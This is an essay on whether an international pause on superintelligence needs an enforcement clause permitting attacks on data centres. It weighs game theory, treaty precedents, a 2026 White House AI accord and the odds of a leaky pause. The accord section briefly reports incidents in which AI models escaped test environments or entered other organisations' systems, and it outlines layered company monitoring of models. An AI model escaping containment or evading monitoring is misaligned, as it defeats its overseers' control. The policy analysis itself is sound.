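A government that would accept chip counts and inspectors might still refuse to sign a treaty that lets others bomb its data centres. Drafters could leave out Article XII, the clause in the MIRI agreement that permits such attacks, and keep the agreement's thresholds, registers and sanctions. A state that had decided to attack could do so without the clause. Writers on a pause disagree about how much a treaty would lose by omitting it, and some think the treaty would fail either way.

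### A treaty with no threat behind it

Supporters of an enforcement clause start from Yudkowsky's point that every law ultimately rests on force. A domestic law that police and courts never enforce soon protects nobody. By this reasoning, a treaty with no credible threat behind it restrains only governments that would have stopped anyway. Scher and colleagues add that inspections can uncover a secret breach but cannot prevent an open one. If a government expels the inspectors and starts a training run that needs only a few weeks, sanctions will be too slow to stop it, leaving only sabotage or an attack.

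This is a good argument for having a credible threat, but a weaker one for writing it into the treaty. Article XII permits the parties to attack but doesn't oblige them to. Even an obligation might add little, since Britain and Italy had promised to help if Germany broke the Locarno Treaty but took no military action when Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland. A threat is credible if the states making it have the means to carry it out, a strong interest in doing so, and a record of carrying out such threats. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants without a treaty clause authorizing it.

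The clause does add the other parties' promise not to retaliate, and rules about targets and public explanations, which would help to keep the incident from spreading if the coalition ever attacked a small state's data centre. But the clause could also make it harder for the United States and China to join. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and Chinese governments have long treated non-interference in other states' affairs as a basic principle. If the clause kept either country out, there would be no coalition to carry out the threat. A pause probably does need other states to be willing to use force against a small violator, but it could rely on that willingness without asking every member to endorse it in advance.

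### Governments that fear their own ASI

Some writers think punishment would be secondary. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026), the American law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly call mutual restraint at the frontier the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on frontier development. If both claims are right, a treaty needs good inspectors much more than penalties.

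This is the stag hunt again. A government races only because it fears its rival will, and inspections address that fear directly. Threats may even hinder inspections, because a government has less reason to admit inspectors whose reports could guide a bombing raid. Iran has given this as its reason for keeping inspectors out of its damaged nuclear sites.

China may have its own reasons for caution. In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* (2026), Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, writes that Beijing cares as much about preserving its political system and social stability as about catching up with the United States. He thinks the Chinese government would impose controls to protect itself if advanced AI hacked state institutions or spread disorder through false information. He sees an early sign of this in China's new AI Safety Governance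 Framework 3.0, which stresses that AI must be safe and controllable.

A treaty that relies on belief alone would need every government able to build ASI to keep believing, for as long as the pause lasted, that ASI would endanger it. Suppose that in each four-year term a government has a 90 percent chance of being led by people who believe this. Over a 20-year pause, the chance that both the American and the Chinese leaders always believe it is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. With five capable governments it is 7 percent. These figures are illustrative and treat each change of leaders as independent, but such a treaty gets weaker with every election and succession.

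Governments that are only somewhat worried about ruin would also need either inspections good enough to make them nearly certain that their rivals were complying, or a penalty for cheating large enough to offset their doubt. In the earlier payoff example, a government that put the risk of ruin at 10 percent found racing as attractive as pausing once it saw a one-in-ten chance that its rival was cheating.

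In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir of Deakin University distinguishes a pause from restraints he calls self-enforcing. A military wants a human to authorise lethal force whatever its enemies do, because a system that escalates by itself endangers its own side first. A crisis hotline also benefits everyone who has one. A pause asks each government to give up an advantage on the assumption that its rival is doing the same, so it fails once one of them suspects cheating. Amir is right about governments that only moderately fear ruin. But in the earlier case where a second racer raised the risk of ruin to 30 percent, pausing was better even if the rival raced, so a government that believed this would not need assurance that its rival had paused.

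### The least scrupulous state

Others think a pause would do harm because great powers would cheat and nobody could stop them. One critic argued this at length in a reply to Yudkowsky's April 2026 essay. The critic agrees with him that attacks on AI researchers are wrong and useless, but thinks a treaty could not prevent extinction either.

The critic's main example is the Budapest Memorandum. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear warheads it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, and no country sent troops to defend Ukraine. The critic concludes that powerful states disregard international law whenever they want. In this view, the superpowers avoided nuclear war because each expected to lose it, and their treaties contributed little.

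The AI race looks different to the people in charge because they think the first state to build ASI might win outright and never face retaliation. The critic thinks they are probably wrong, because an ASI that nobody can control would be a catastrophe whoever built it. But governments act on the payoffs they perceive. Climate scientists eventually gathered enough evidence for a consensus, and most governments still did little. The critic argues that the decisive evidence about ASI may arrive too late for anyone to act on it.

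The most cautious laboratories would then obey a treaty, while governments of the kind that ran Biopreparat would carry on in secret. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants to slow AI down, opposes a full stop for a similar reason. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay of 30 November, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

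China's record at sea supports the doubts about great powers. In 2016, in a case brought by the Philippines, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. The Chinese foreign ministry called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper" (Browne 2026, *China's maritime playbook for AI*), and China's coast guard has kept up its pressure on Philippine boats. Browne, the China editor of the news site Semafor, sees no prospect of an arms-control agreement on powerful AI models, because Beijing would regard it as containment.

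Readers who replied to the critic accepted some of these points but disputed the critic's conclusions. North Korea was strongly motivated to build nuclear weapons, yet it took 21 years from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to its first nuclear test, so the treaty may have slowed it. Governments have given Ukraine a great deal of military aid, although few people think its defeat would end humanity, so they might take larger risks over ASI.

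The Budapest Memorandum is also a weak precedent for an enforced treaty. It had no inspectors or penalties, and its signatories did not promise to defend Ukraine. They agreed only to consult each other, and to go to the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Russia, which violated the memorandum, has a veto there. The episode is a reason not to trust a great power's signature, but it also supports the case for writing consequences into a treaty.

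The argument about unscrupulous states is much stronger against a pause by one country than against one with inspections on both sides. Chinese officials could also make that argument about the United States, which left the nuclear deal with Iran while inspectors were still confirming Iran's compliance. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed surveillance programmes that American agencies had hidden from most of the American public. Either government could plausibly suspect that the other's secret services were working around a treaty that the other's diplomats had signed in good faith.

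It is also unclear how large a lead the United States would be risking. Trump puts it at a year or more, but Lee cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that in March the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on its measure. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it in second place for good, and concludes that Washington must be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual one.

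### Starting small

Governments could postpone the question of force by agreeing on modest measures first and adding obligations as trust and monitoring grow. Scher and colleagues at MIRI accept that there is no political will for their full agreement, so they propose reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building between governments. They point out that arms control has usually developed this way, and that the easier steps could begin at once.

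The ozone treaties are the best precedent for starting with a weak agreement and strengthening it later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to little more than research and cooperation. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries moved their deadline to 1996. By then companies had found substitutes, and the evidence of damage was stronger. A demand for a total ban in 1985 would probably have produced no treaty.

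Harold Koh, a Yale professor and former legal adviser to the US State Department, has argued since the 1990s that governments come to obey international law by dealing with each other repeatedly under it, until its rules become part of their own laws and routines. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) treat AI company leaders' warnings as grounds for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

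Much of what the United States and China have agreed so far would count as a first stage. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes their dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. These measures include no verification or enforcement and do not restrain either country's AI. Lee Jae-min (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, thinks that a comprehensive agreement could take years and that emergency measures like the hotline may be the minimum rivals can agree on. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, propose that technical experts exchange methods of testing models and leave export controls out of the discussion. They hope this could grow into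 a wider international framework for managing technical risks, but not for regulating AI globally.

The obvious reply is that AI will keep advancing while countries negotiate. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* gives the example of rules for cyberspace. A UN group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure. Talks broke down in 2017 and then split into two parallel tracks, one sponsored by Russia and the other by the United States. In 2021 both tracks reaffirmed the norms, which are still not binding.

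Even the ozone timetable would be slow, since five years passed between the Vienna Convention and the agreement to end the use of CFCs. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train at the start of a five-year process would take about 4 × 10^24 at the end. Inspectors prepared to watch for giant data centres would then have to look for medium-sized ones. Scher and colleagues make much the same argument against delay, and add that governments may build secret facilities in the meantime.

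A staged plan need not waste this time if its early steps are ones that a later pause would need anyway. A hotline or a seminar on testing would build some trust but would not help locate the chips. A shared chip register, trained inspectors and tested monitoring equipment would all take a year or more to prepare, and governments could start on them before deciding to pause. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, lists "capability restraint" with safety research and risk evaluation as the three things on which safe development depends, and treats the ability to hold back as something to develop in its own right. Governments that wanted a gradual approach to end in a pause would therefore do well to begin with the chips, although Washington and Beijing would find this step the hardest to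 accept.

### The White House accord

The United States recently tried a domestic commitment without enforcement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The accord followed several incidents in which AI models had got out of their test environments or into other organisations' systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of it.

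The accord sets no limit on training and names no consequence for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised its "self-policing". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments in the United States for security risks, compares the accord with the agreements CFIUS negotiates. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, so no auditor could find them in breach. The word "will" appears once, in a promise to hold regular meetings about standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or testing method, so companies could choose very different tests and all claim to comply.

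The companies have since set dates for their commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after they met officials on 3 December, the White House announced that they had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. A company that had done nothing for the first two months would therefore not yet be late. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after Trump announced it, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

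Anthropic has done more than the accord calls for. It postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, will move more than 100 other employees, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller research runs continue. Hours after Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

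So companies do sometimes hold back without any threat of punishment. But the six-week delay is short, outsiders have to take most of the account on trust, and it is only one company's choice. If every American laboratory copied it and no Chinese one did, the delay would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead. Amodei himself concludes that voluntary measures are not enough and that only a law can make all companies comply. He wants independent evaluators inside companies, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

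Companies at least have a government above them that could pass such a law. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, writes that Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in the new Congress. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to pass. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin expects more agreement on narrower measures, including stricter export controls and action against chip smuggling, which he thinks would strengthen America's position if it ever sought an AI treaty with China.

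### How dangerous leaders think ASI is

The dispute over enforcement depends heavily on what leaders believe, and the public evidence suggests that neither the US nor the Chinese government is very frightened of AI. At the APEC summit in November, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that need watching, VOA reported. He has also said that "whoever wins AI wins". China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* notes that both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Both have warned about human control of AI, but those warnings have required them to give up little.

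Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. In the earlier payoff example, a state stopped gaining from racing alone once the risk reached about 9 percent, so leaders who accepted the experts' figure would be close to the point where punishment is unnecessary. That threshold depends on invented payoffs, and it would be higher for leaders who cared less about ruin or more about winning.

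Some of the people building the technology sound less confident than the politicians. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field. Amodei still thinks AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His belief that safe development is possible matters most for enforcement, because people who trust their own safety methods have a reason to continue even if they think everyone else is dangerous.

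Public opinion is hard to interpret. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. But many of the 64 percent may be concerned about jobs, electricity or inequality. Those worries give a government no reason to fear its own secret project. Voters who want a slowdown for these reasons might support a treaty and then lose interest if the economy improved.

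Governments with little frontier development of their own are more willing to accept limits. The European Union and twenty countries, including Canada, Germany and Singapore, have called for AI to remain under human control, possibly with a global oversight body. The United States and China did not sign, and at the UN Security Council a White House adviser rejected centralised international control. Fear over the incidents that led to the accord has so far moved Washington only as far as voluntary audits.

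### How small a dangerous project can be

If ASI needs a vast data centre, other states can see the project and have time to argue about it, but if a few thousand chips are enough, they may have to choose between striking on weak evidence and doing nothing. Yudkowsky's critic thinks that a country such as Russia could avoid AI chips and spread training across tens of thousands of ordinary servers, which satellites would not detect.

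A rough calculation suggests that ordinary servers could be used to break a pause only if the training limit is low. A good modern server without AI chips does perhaps a hundredth of the arithmetic of an H100, so 50,000 of them would match about 500 H100s. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two months. Reaching 10^27 would take them about 160 years, even if their slow connections caused no delay, so they can't be used to match the largest models today. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year for four years, the same task would take about two years.

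The critic expects a treaty to speed this up, because researchers who cannot use big clusters will look for methods that don't need them. That is a good reason to restrict research, as MIRI proposes, but nobody knows whether governments could enforce the restriction. Scher and colleagues also warn that approaches other than today's deep learning might need far less computing power, and that their agreement would not be robust if so. On hardware, Amir points out that soon after Washington tightened its export controls, the Chinese firm SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were meant to prevent. The chips did not close the gap with Nvidia, so the controls may have slowed China without stopping it.

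### Whether the enforcers would act

The critic thinks governments today often make the strongest possible commitments and then retreat while claiming success. Iran is the main counterexample. The United States kept sanctions on it for decades and, with Israel, eventually bombed it, despite the drawbacks. But the United States had far less to fear from Iran than from a nuclear power. No government has gone that far against a country that could destroy it, and China faced no comparable penalty for rejecting the Hague ruling.

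Under a pause treaty, each country's own officials would be the first enforcers, and they would have to stop their own companies. There is some evidence that Washington can do this. Amir recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone. Anthropic also objected that rival systems could already reproduce the problem that had worried the department. Washington plainly has some power to act, though acting against one company at a time may just move the danger to another. The accord suggests that Washington prefers not to use this power.

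Beijing controls its companies more tightly than Washington does, so it could probably stop them more easily. For the same reason, outsiders would find it harder to believe that a Chinese company had broken the rules without the government's permission.

### What a leaky pause is worth

A treaty may be better than none even if a determined state could cheat. Readers who responded to the critic argued that a flawed pause could still gain years, perhaps a decade, because a secret programme would need to gather researchers and chips and then keep going without the open exchange the field now depends on. The critic had already argued that those years would favour the wrong side, and that an ASI in the hands of a brutal dictatorship could be worse than death.

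Both could be right, depending on the numbers. Suppose an open race has a 20 percent chance of ending in ruin, and a secret project that succeeds in building ASI has a 40 percent chance, because it is hurried and few people can check its work. If no secret project succeeds, the parties eventually build ASI together, at whatever risk remains after their research. The table gives the total chance of ruin with a pause.

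| Chance that a secret project succeeds | Research cuts the risk to 10% | Research cuts it to 15% | No progress, risk stays at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 18% | 22% |
| 30% | 19% | 23% | 26% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 30% |

If research halves the risk, the pause is worth having as long as the chance of a successful secret project is below 33 percent. If research achieves nothing, any such chance makes the pause worse than the race, although the pause still gives people some extra years. The critic's fear of dictators lowers the limit from 33 to 17 percent if a secret builder's safe victory counts as half as bad as ruin, compared with the result of an open race.

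In this calculation, enforcement clauses help only by reducing leaks. A clause that cut the chance of a successful secret project from 30 to 10 percent would lower the total risk from 19 to 13 percent if research went well. If the same clause had a one in three chance of keeping China or the United States out, which would leave the world with an open race, the average risk would be about 15 percent, still below 19. The clause would do more harm than good only if that chance were above roughly six in seven.

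Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a covert project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building ASI themselves. In the table's terms, a pause that has worked well is more tempting to end. Once research has cut the risk to 10 percent, restarting openly could look better than staying paused with a 30 percent chance of a leak, provided that the rush to finish did not push the risk back up. Strong evidence of cheating would then be a reason to abandon the pause, and a government that already wanted to abandon it would have a motive to exaggerate the evidence.
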